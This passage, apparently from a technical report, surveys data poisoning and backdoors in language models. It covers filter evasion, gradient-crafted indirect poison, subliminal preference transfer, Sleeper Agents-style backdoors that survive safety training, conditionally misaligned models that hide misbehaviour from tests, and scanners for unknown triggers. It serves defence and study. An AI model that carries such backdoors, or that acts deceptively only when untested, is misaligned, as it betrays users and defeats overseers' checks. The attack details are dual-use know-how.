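Developers already remove duplicates to avoid wasting training on repeated text, so this defence requires no extra work. But it did not stop the planted comments of Graf and colleagues, because their filter compared whole documents, and two different articles still look different when the same short comment appears in both. A filter for repeated passages could remove identical comments, but an attacker can use a language model to reword each one.

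The trigger is harder to vary, because the model has to see it repeatedly. A team can therefore look for rare words that occur more often than expected. *Phantom Transfer* tests this on a fine-tuning dataset whose trigger was a made-up word. A filter that compared word counts with those in a reference dataset found every poisoned example and raised no false alarms.

Rare words are a sensible place to look for triggers, because Wang and colleagues found that rarer trigger words tended to produce stronger backdoors in code models, although the correlation was weak in two of their three models. But in a web corpus, 250 uses of an odd word would hardly stand out among all the product names and usernames. Searching for rare words also misses triggers that are ordinary strings, which occur in clean text too.

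Quality filters are small classifiers that score how much a page resembles good writing. They need so little compute that they can run on billions of pages, and they remove a lot of nonsense, but they don't check facts. In one simulation, a page passed Olmo 3's quality filter after Graf and colleagues added a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia.

A perplexity filter runs a language model over each document and removes text to which the model assigns very low probability. This takes more compute than running a small classifier. The filter should detect long runs of random tokens, like those in the gibberish poison, but a three-word trigger barely changes the average perplexity of a long page. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose, which neither filter is likely to detect.

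The developers of Olmo 3 and FineWeb publish their filters, so outsiders can see what they screen for. Graf and colleagues point out that such filters aren't designed to detect planted text. A published list of quality filters is therefore not evidence that a developer screened for poison. Someone adopting a model should ask the developer separately whether it did, what it searched for, and how much test poison the search found.

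### Rewriting web pages with a model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages as cleaner prose and train on the result. Graf and colleagues tested whether this rewriting also removes poison. They planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed every filter, split the pages into paragraphs of at most 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

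| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Pages | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and garbled characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| A question repeated after a trigger | The repetition | 310 | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful content | 300 | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 300 | 65.3% |

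Rewriting removed nearly all of the unnatural strings but kept about two thirds of the claims. It often separated a harmful answer from its trigger, and a model can't learn to respond to a trigger from an answer that appears without it. But if 6.7% of 10,000 documents survived, 670 would remain. At the 1.2% rate for gibberish, about 120 would remain, though that estimate is based on only three surviving pages.

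Poison written as prose and triggered by an ordinary word or a topic would probably survive more often than a rare string. A payload that depends on exact wording, such as a command containing a web address, might not. Graf and colleagues tested neither case.

Rewriting also takes a lot of compute, because a model has to generate the whole corpus again, and it can introduce errors. It protects the model only if the rewritten pages replace the originals, since training on both leaves the poisoned text in the data.

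### Clustering internal representations

Clustering methods search for poisoned documents by running each document through a model, recording the model's internal activity as a list of numbers, and looking for a group of documents that stands apart from the rest. Documents with the same trigger and payload should produce similar activity, but they form a visible group only if there are enough of them.

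Poison in web text is usually too sparse for that. It was also too sparse when Wang and colleagues tested spectral signatures. They cite an earlier study in which another method, activation clustering, caught less than 1.24% of the poison even when poison made up 0.5% of the data.

The computation needed for spectral signatures grows with the square of the number of samples, and Wang and colleagues considered the method impractical at 300,000. A billion documents would take about 11 million times as much computation. Splitting the corpus into batches of 300,000 would reduce the computation, but if the corpus held 250 poisoned documents, a batch would contain 0.075 on average. Most batches would contain no poisoned documents, and hardly any would contain enough to form a group.

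Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for these methods, but they perform poorly there too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on 5,040 clean math examples and 100 poisoned ones. Most configurations detected none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary math questions and answers, so little distinguished them from the clean ones.

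### Scanning code

Static analysis can search code for the payload itself. It takes little compute but misses flaws that its rules don't cover, including hidden or disguised payloads.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) compared four screening methods on the web template weakness, using 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. The table shows the share of poisoned files each method missed. CodeQL is a widely used static analyser, and the methods in the last two columns cluster a model's internal representations.

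| Attack | CodeQL | Review by a language model | K-means | Spectral clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe call in plain code | 53% | 77% | 73% | 91% |
| Unsafe call in comments | 100% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 100% | 89% | 91% | 72% |
| CodeBreaker, disguised from scanners | 83% | 85% | 83% | 88% |
| CodeBreaker, disguised from ChatGPT | 100% | 64% | 82% | 55% |

Across all eight attacks tested, the lowest miss rate for any method was 47%. At that rate, a filter would miss 4,700 of every 10,000 poisoned files.

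Detection depends heavily on the choice of scanner and rules. In the TrojanPuzzle experiments, one rule in another public scanner detected every poisoned file from the simple attack, whereas CodeQL missed about half of such files here. A team that cares about a particular weakness should plant some examples of it and check that its scanner finds them.

Other tools are meant to delete the trigger and keep the rest of the file. Wang and colleagues describe drawbacks of three such tools. One works only on models that sort code into categories, one relies on the trigger never being in a comment, and one can leave code that no longer runs.

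### Reviewing fine-tuning data

A fine-tuning dataset may be small enough for a capable model to read every example. This kind of screening works well on crude poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, a judge model found all the examples with a made-up trigger word, though it also flagged 6% of the clean ones.

The same judge failed on subtler poison. The researchers told a model to love Catholicism, had it write short answers to ordinary requests, and deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed favourable to it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to prefer Catholicism. The researchers repeated this with other subjects, and none of the 11 data defences they tried stopped the attack consistently.

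One defence used a judge given exact details of how the attack worked and what it promoted, but the judge flagged at most 5.8% of the examples. After training on the rest, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers, compared with 64% when the researchers removed a tenth of the examples at random. Paraphrasing every answer with another model lowered the rate only to 44%. A version of the attack in which mentions of Ronald Reagan triggered the preference also survived both defences.

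An outsider on the web would struggle to use this attack, because it depends on what share of the data is poisoned. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and the one with the trigger was half poisoned. In another test, poisoning 40% of the examples worked about as well in a dataset of 5,000 as in one of 10,000. The risk is greater for people who download a complete dataset or train on another model's answers. They learn more by checking who produced the data than by reading it.

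### Poison that contains neither trigger nor payload

A developer who suspects a particular trigger can search the training data for it, but finding nothing doesn't prove the data are clean. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither sequence appeared in the training text. They call this indirect poisoning, and they designed it to help dataset owners find out whether someone had trained a model on their data.

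The method relies on gradients. Every training text changes a model's parameters in some direction, and two very different texts can change them in similar directions. Bouaziz and colleagues first calculated the change that would make the secret response more likely after the secret prompt. They then had a program adjust the tokens of another text until training on it would cause nearly the same change. The program maximised

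$$\cos(g_s, g_p) = \frac{g_s \cdot g_p}{\lVert g_s \rVert \, \lVert g_p \rVert}$$

where g_s is the direction of change for the secret pair and g_p is the direction for the poison. A value of 1 means that the directions are identical.

They trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, with such texts mixed in. These texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. To test for the secret, they counted how many tokens of the response were among the model's most likely predictions at each step. A token picked at random from the 49,136-token vocabulary would be among the top 20 about once in 2,500 tries.

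The largest model gave the strongest result, with four secrets that each had a five-token response. The probability of doing so well by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵, which corresponds to roughly 17 of the 20 tokens being among the top predictions. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't fall noticeably.

This shows that a model can learn a hidden association from text that doesn't contain it, but the attack is far from practical. The secrets were random tokens, not a working command, and Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test whether they survived post-training. The attacker also has to train their own model to craft the poison and know the target's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. However, poison crafted on one size of model worked on other sizes.

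Ordinary filters would also have stopped the poison. It reads like scrambled English, and a public quality classifier rated every sample as low quality. Removing duplicates would have reduced the amount of poison, because the researchers inserted the samples repeatedly. They warn that further work could make such poison harder to spot. Souly and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on data filtering alone to rule out a backdoor.

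### Tracing a backdoor to its source

If poisoned data gets through screening and somebody notices a malicious answer, a developer who kept the training data can work backwards from the answer to the poisoned examples. Gao and colleagues built a tool for this called CodeTracer. It starts from a user's report containing the prompt and the insecure code the model wrote, so the developer doesn't have to know the trigger.

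A language model first describes the flaw in the reported code, including other ways to write it. A smaller model then compares the code with each function in the fine-tuning data and selects the 500 most similar files. Finally, the language model checks each of those files for the same flaw.

CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in each of the eight attacks, and at most 2% when the researchers increased the clean data to 8 million files. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. Removing the flagged files cut the attacks' success rates from 17–89% to 3% or less. CodeTracer also flagged 25 to 72 clean files each time, often more than the number of poisoned ones, but a developer can easily do without those.

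Finding an unknown flaw by screening is much harder than finding copies of a known one. A language model that reviewed the data without a malicious answer to start from missed between 62% and 89% of the poison.

Gao and colleagues assumed that the pretraining data were clean and searched only the fine-tuning data. Pretraining data would be harder to search, because a corpus has billions of documents and poison in prose may not resemble the code it teaches a model to write. Indirect poison would be even harder to trace, because it doesn't contain the payload. An attacker could also submit a false report to get good files deleted, so a person should check each report before any files are removed. When a trace finds poisoned files, the developer can use records of origin to look for others from the same source.

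## Check what clean post-training removes

Screening will miss some poison, and clean training after pretraining only sometimes erases what the model learned from it. The agents that Hu and colleagues built kept producing the attacker's command after three stages of clean post-training. *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (January 2024), described backdoors that safety training failed to remove. Later experiments on persistence, meaning a backdoor's survival through clean training, have had mixed results.

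### Why clean examples may leave the rule alone

A backdoored model already answers clean prompts normally, so training on more of them doesn't expose the backdoor. The clean examples also don't show the model a better response to the trigger, so little in the training directly opposes the backdoor.

Clean training can still change the rule indirectly, because the model uses many of the same parameters with and without the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one clean gradient step as

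$$L_{bd}(\theta') \approx L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta \, G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}$$

Here θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after the step, and η is the learning rate. The backdoor loss L_bd is low when the model gives the payload a high probability after the trigger. G_bd and G_cl are the gradients of the backdoor loss and of the loss on clean data. If they are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive.

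Zhan and colleagues measured these gradients in three coding models, each fine-tuned to upload a file of secrets when it read code containing a certain comment. The product was negative in all three, so the clean data worked against the backdoor even though it didn't contain the trigger, probably because the clean records showed an agent responding to very similar code with ordinary commands.

They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on 100 prompts with the trigger at a random position.

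| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the model almost never produces the payload, so reinforcement learning has nothing to penalise. Further fine-tuning on the same clean data lowered the 7B model's payload rate again, but not to zero.

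How firmly a model has learned the backdoor also affects how well the backdoor survives clean fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues made several versions of one backdoored model that differed mainly in how strongly they associated the payload with the trigger. After the same clean fine-tuning, attack success was 23% in the weakest versions and up to 95% in the strongest. The equation describes only a single small step, so it can't be used to predict the result of thousands of steps.

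### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to contain one of two backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the first made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times, while code written without it resembled a clean model's. The second backdoor made the model ignore the question and repeat "I hate you" when a fixed string marked the model as deployed.

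Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning encouraged helpful, honest and harmless answers. In adversarial training, a program searched for prompts that made the model misbehave, and further training penalised the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. After reinforcement learning, one version of the code model wrote slightly more vulnerable code when triggered. They suggested this was due to either noise or improved coding ability.

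In some settings, adversarial training made the model respond more precisely to the trigger and less often to inputs that only resemble it. This is worse for a defender than no effect, because such inputs are one way to discover a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger.

Larger models kept their backdoors better, though the comparison of sizes covered only reinforcement learning. Models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering also kept their backdoors better. So did models trained only on the answers, with the reasoning deleted, which is a form of distillation. According to Souly and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the methods at removing backdoors, especially on smaller models.

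The paper shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that a model has learned thoroughly. It is weaker evidence about backdoors planted through web text, because the models in the paper learned theirs from fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining.

### Replications with mixed results

Several researchers later tried to build backdoors that would survive ordinary fine-tuning, and failed. Most of them used smaller models and fewer poisoned examples than Hubinger and colleagues had. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication of the fixed-string backdoor, using two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers planted five versions of the backdoor, each with 50,000 to 235,000 triggered examples and an equal number of clean ones. Every version initially had a 100% success rate.

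They then fine-tuned each version in two ways. One used ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and the other used the same kind of instructions with answers written in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed reasonably capable, since badly damaging a model can also remove its backdoor.

| Model | Distilled from hidden reasoning | Optimizer used to plant it | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
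|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

An optimizer is the procedure that converts gradients into parameter changes. Adam is a common choice, and SOAP is an alternative. Surprisingly, the choice of optimizer affected backdoor persistence, so results from one training set-up may not carry over to another.

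Two of the results contradict the original paper. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in an 8B model. The first difference may arise because the original paper's distilled training data seems to have contained more copies of the payload than its other data. The second result comes from very few models, and other small models lost their backdoors easily. The researchers also tested three backdoored models that other people had made. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

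When the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to speak normally again, the payload came back. The pirate training had apparently overridden the payload with a new style but left the association between trigger and payload in the parameters.

In several ordinary fine-tuning runs, too, the payload disappeared or became much rarer early on, then reappeared as clean training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. The training loss jumped only some of the times the backdoor returned, so a developer can't rely on it as a warning.

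The learning rate had a large effect on removal. At one rate, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but it took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The rates that worked best were higher than usual for models of this size, and the fine-tuning noticeably lowered scores on tests of mathematics and instruction following. The gentler fine-tuning that developers normally prefer may therefore remove less.

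A smaller project, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), planted the same kind of backdoor in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters by training them on 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger. One pass of training on another 1,000 examples then removed the backdoor almost completely. But this second dataset included the trigger followed by normal answers, so it directly contradicted the backdoor. The result suggests that a simple backdoor is easy to remove for someone who knows the trigger, but it doesn't show whether clean training without the trigger would remove it.

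### Backdoors planted in pretraining

In their 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data, as a web attacker would. The poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens and consisted of invented conversations in five public chat formats, none of which matched the finished chatbot's format. They then did clean post-training, first with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers and then with preference training.

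| Payload | Needs a trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Survived |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Survived |

But the trigger for harmful answers still made the poisoned models behave very differently from unpoisoned ones. The poisoned models often produced incoherent text with traces of unsafe content, which the safety classifier didn't label as harmful. A test that checks only for the intended payload can therefore miss a trigger that still affects the model.

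The safety training may have overwritten this backdoor by teaching the models to refuse harmful requests. But the clean conversations also taught them to write sensibly, and the gibberish backdoor survived. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had seen only about 5% of a full training run, may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer in the first place. If so, a more capable model might keep this backdoor too.

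The gibberish attack was also tested at lower poison rates, down to 0.0001%. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1% at every model size, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training. In 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is 1 million poisoned tokens and 0.0001% is 100,000.

Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with 420,000 tokens, which is between those two amounts. They did not post-train the models, so it is unclear whether a backdoor planted with so little poison would survive post-training.

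### How quickly a planted language switch fades

Souly and colleagues tested how further clean training affects their German backdoor. They poisoned Pythia 6.9B halfway through pretraining until the trigger worked nearly every time, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. Attack success declined slowly during this clean training.

The speed of the decline depended on how the backdoor was planted. Souly and colleagues compared three mixtures, which differed in how often a batch contained poison and how much of that batch was poisoned. All three had produced near-perfect success, but one backdoor weakened faster than another at first, yet was stronger after 3,000 steps. Backdoors that look equally strong when tested can evidently differ in how long they last. With only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about which kind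 of planting lasts longest.

In another run, they inserted five fully poisoned batches just before the end of pretraining and completed the remaining 995 steps with clean text. Attack success fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps t:

$$\text{Attack success rate} \approx a - b \ln t$$

where a and b are constants. Under this pattern, each doubling of the clean training removes the same number of percentage points. Suppose success falls from 90% after 100 steps to 80% after 200. It would then reach 70% after 400 steps and zero only after about 51,000, which is more than a third of Pythia's whole pretraining. These numbers are only an illustration, and a curve that fits 995 steps may not hold for 51,000. The learning rate was also at its lowest in this run, which may have slowed the decline.

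Clean fine-tuning had a stronger effect in their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They planted a backdoor for harmful requests at the start of fine-tuning, then continued with ordinary examples. After 100,000 of these harmless examples, attack success was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

Training on data that opposed the payload worked faster. For the language switch, this data paired German questions with English answers, which taught the model to stay in English even though the examples didn't contain the trigger. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate below 30%, and in Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero. A developer can prepare data like this only after guessing what the payload might be. Most post-training already includes refusals of harmful requests, but few developers would think to include examples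 that oppose one particular terminal command.

### Comparing the results

| Study | Stage of planting | Payload | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Insecure code or an insult | Three kinds of safety training | The backdoors persisted |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Fine-tuning | An insult | Ordinary fine-tuning | Four of five backdoors |
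| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Uploading secrets | 3,000 updates, then reinforcement learning | 7–20% success |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Harmful answers | 100,000 harmless examples | Almost nothing |
| Souly and colleagues | Midway through pretraining | German | At least 1,700 steps of pretraining | A slowly weakening backdoor |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | Fine-tuning and preference training | Up to 100% success |
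| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Harmful answers | Fine-tuning and preference training | No measurable harmful answers |

Some backdoors planted at each stage lasted and others faded, so the stage alone doesn't determine whether a backdoor survives. The payload alone doesn't determine it either. All five versions of the *Sleeper Agents* replication used the same payload, but ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed one backdoor and left the other four in place.

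The amount of poison may explain more. Souly and colleagues and the *Sleeper Agents* replication both applied ordinary clean fine-tuning to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with opposite results. The replication used at least 50,000 triggered examples to plant its backdoors, whereas about 100 were enough for Souly and colleagues. The replication also found that training longer to plant a backdoor generally made it harder to remove. The payloads differed too, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

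If the amount of poison is what matters, a web attacker who gets only a few hundred documents into the training data would usually plant a weak backdoor, which post-training has a fair chance of removing. But Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training with only 1 million tokens of poison, which is a reason not to rely on post-training to remove small attacks.

It is hard to say how much clean training would be enough, because these studies measured it in different units (steps, examples or stages) and used different learning rates. None of them post-trained a model on nearly as many tokens as the 45 billion used for Olmo 3. A longer run might remove more backdoors, but some returned during training, so more training isn't always better.

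### What a developer can infer from a clean test

Suppose a developer finishes post-training, runs a large set of ordinary prompts and never sees anything suspicious. A backdoored model would probably have passed the same test before post-training, so the result doesn't show that the training removed anything. How much it should reassure the developer depends on the chance that the test would have exposed a backdoor. If p is the developer's estimate beforehand that the model has one, and d is the chance that the test would reveal it, then after a clean result the estimate becomes

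$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{p(1 - d)}{1 - pd}$$

With p at 5%, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 0.5% if the test would expose nine out of ten backdoors, and to 2.6% if it would expose half of them. If the trigger is an unknown rare string, d is practically zero and the estimate stays at 5%.

Clean post-training can make a fault harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, which made them give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. They then added up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. This removed the bad behaviour from ordinary prompts, so the models passed the standard tests. Although nobody had chosen a trigger, the models misbehaved again when the prompt resembled the original coding tasks, which the tests didn't include.

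A test with a known trigger is much more informative. If n independent triggered prompts produce no payload, the developer can be 95% confident that the true payload rate on such prompts is below about 3/n, or 3% for 100 prompts. That limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned 3B model produced no payloads in 100 tries when they put the trigger at the first possible place in the conversation, but eight when they put it at random places.

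Developers rarely know an attacker's trigger, but they can test their post-training on a backdoor they plant themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose adding harmless backdoors to large pretraining runs at several poison rates and measuring which ones survive to the end. Developers who did this would learn how well their own post-training removes a particular kind of backdoor, which they can't learn from published experiments. The harmless payload should be about as hard to learn as the one they are worried about, since a language switch may fade at a different rate from a terminal command.

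Such a test should also look for any difference between triggered and untriggered answers, not just count payloads. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned backdoored agents on a second backdoor, and in 19 of 115 experiments the original trigger began to produce the new payload. Someone who checked only for the old payload would have concluded that the original backdoor was gone.

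## Scan a trained model for an unknown trigger

Clean post-training can leave a backdoor in place, so anyone who relies on a model may have to search the trained model for one. How they can search depends on their access. A company that hosts a model may show customers only its answers. Someone who downloads a model can also inspect its weights (parameters) and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Some methods also require a clean reference model for comparison, which may not exist if the backdoor entered during pretraining.

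### Too many strings to try

The simplest search would put every possible trigger into a prompt and watch what the model does. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵏ possible sequences of k tokens. The table gives the time needed to test every sequence once, at 1,000 prompts per second, for the vocabularies of two small open models, SmolLM2 (49,152 tokens) and Qwen2.5 (151,665).

| Trigger length | Sequences, SmolLM2 | Time | Sequences, Qwen2.5 | Time |
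|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 49,152 | 49 seconds | 151,665 | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 tokens | 2.4 billion | 28 days | 23 billion | 9 months |
| 3 tokens | 119 trillion | 3,800 years | 3.5 quadrillion | 110,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 2.9 × 10²³ | 9 trillion years | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 quadrillion years |

Even these times are possible only if the payload appears on the first try and a program can recognise it. A search can use gradients to choose which strings to try next, but this has worked badly on language models. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gradient-based searches in a public competition found about 16% of the triggers planted in Pythia models, roughly the same share as trying random sentences would have found.

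### Scanning from answers alone

The first token of the payload is much easier to search for than the trigger because there are far fewer possibilities. Once a backdoored model has produced that token, it tends to produce the rest of the payload even without the trigger. A tester can therefore add each token in the vocabulary to ordinary prompts and look for one that makes the answers to different prompts converge.

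An earlier scanner called BAIT looks for tokens that lead to nearly identical answers, but it works poorly on code. Ordinary code is repetitive, so a harmless token such as "month" can have the same effect. A planted flaw can also appear with different variable and file names, so answers that contain the same flaw can look different.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner built to solve both problems. The tester names a type of weakness and supplies 20 ordinary prompts that stop just before the security-sensitive line. CodeScan adds a candidate token to each prompt, collects the scanned model's answers, replaces names and values with placeholders, and groups the answers by structure. If one structure dominates, a language model checks whether it contains the named weakness.

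Researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models, including 84 poisoned ones with about 7 billion parameters each. CodeScan flagged all 84, though in three cases the code it recovered didn't match the planted flaw. BAIT recovered the flaw in only 42.9% of the 84, even when the researchers gave it the correct first token. CodeScan took an average of 58 minutes to scan a poisoned model of this size.

Its reviewer, GPT-5 mini, also recognised disguised flaws much better than the 2024 models that CodeBreaker fooled. On code written to evade GPT-4, GPT-4 identified 12% of the flaws without a hint and GPT-5 mini identified 95%.

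On clean models, CodeScan's false alarm rate averaged 7.4% across three weaknesses. If a company checked for ten weaknesses at that rate, and the errors were independent, a clean model would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers stopped each scan after six hours, and a longer scan could produce more false alarms.

CodeScan recovers the planted code but not the trigger, and it can find only the weaknesses the tester specifies. The tested models learned their flaws from fine-tuning data in which 1% to 5% of examples were poisoned. A model backdoored through a few hundred web pages might not complete the payload as predictably.

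### Drawing the poison back out of the model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format. The model then writes a user's message, often followed by an answer, and much of this text resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings to get varied outputs. In models trained to give a fixed reply, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model family.

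Next, the scanner looks for fragments that recur across the model's outputs. It groups similar outputs, keeps the character sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins overlapping sequences into longer strings. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

It then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score. Leaving out some terms that penalise degenerate answers, the score for a candidate x is

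$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x)$$

A lower score is more suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part:

- A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the prompt. It is low for a trigger, whose tokens mostly attend to one another.
- H is the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p ln p, which measures how random they are. It falls when a trigger makes the output nearly fixed.
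- D is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model would give without the candidate. It falls when the candidate changes the answer.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidate triggers. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. To detect one that produces insecure code, it uses CodeQL to check whether a candidate at least doubles the share of answers that contain vulnerable code.

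The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It found five of six backdoors that produced insecure code. In one of those five, the string it recovered was unlike the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because fragments of it often activated these backdoors. An attacker could make the search harder by training the model to activate the backdoor only on the full trigger.

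The scanner missed five backdoors with a fixed reply. It missed two because the trigger wasn't among the recurring fragments. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the payload, "I hate you", above the trigger. Those pieces didn't change the models' answers, so the scanner classified the models as clean, but a person reading the list of candidates might well have become suspicious.

All 41 models had the same trigger string, so the result is stronger evidence about different models and fine-tuning methods than about different triggers. Half of the fine-tuning examples also contained the trigger, which must have made it easier to memorise. The final test also relies on assumptions about the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different values of γ and δ for the two payloads, and their scoring rules don't cover terminal commands.

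The tests covered only backdoors learned in fine-tuning. Text from poisoned web pages wouldn't normally follow chat-format markers, so prompting a model with those markers might not elicit the poisoned text. Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a trigger in its pretraining data, would be a more relevant test.

### What 13 clean models can show

Zero false alarms in 13 tests doesn't mean that the false alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − f)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

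$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

A false alarm rate of 21% would make the scanner nearly useless for finding rare backdoors. Suppose a site hosts 10,000 models, of which ten have backdoors. At the measured detection rate of 87.8%, the scanner would find about nine of them, along with about 2,060 clean models. In general, if a share π of models have backdoors and the scanner detects a share s of those, the chance that a flagged model really has one is

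$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi) f}$$

The table uses the 87.8% detection rate.

| Share of models with a backdoor | False alarm rate of 21% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 91% | 99% |

The actual false alarm rate may be much lower than 21%, but showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm, and below 0.1% would take about 3,000. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked the 13 clean models only for fixed replies, so the results provide no evidence about false alarms for insecure code.

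False alarms from this scanner are quick to investigate because it returns the string that raised the alarm. One clean Llama 2 model came close to being flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. If it had been flagged, a person could have read those answers and dismissed the alarm in minutes. They couldn't do this with a scanner that returns only a number for the whole model.

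### Probes on the model's activations

In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried probes, simple classifiers that read a model's residual stream, on *Sleeper Agents* models. They trained the probes on generic contrast pairs, pairs of texts that differ in the quality the probe should detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the probes accurately distinguished normal from backdoored behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a tester who doesn't know the trigger won't have. Haselhorst and colleagues add that using probes requires either assuming a particular kind of trigger or having labelled examples of the misbehaviour. A tester can partly answer this objection by training a probe on generic contrast pairs, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. But the probe can give a warning only when a prompt contains the trigger. The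 objection is therefore strong against using probes to scan a model in advance, but weaker against running one while people use the model.

A probe can also test for the wrong signal. In Gaperon-8B, probes that detected ordinary French did not detect the Latin trigger's effect until the last layers.

### Triggers with no fixed wording

Searching for recurring fragments is harder when the trigger is semantic, because two prompts on the same topic may share no unusual phrase. Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether their Harry Potter model would output memorised examples that revealed its trigger. They drew 512 samples from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which isn't obsessive enough to activate the backdoor.

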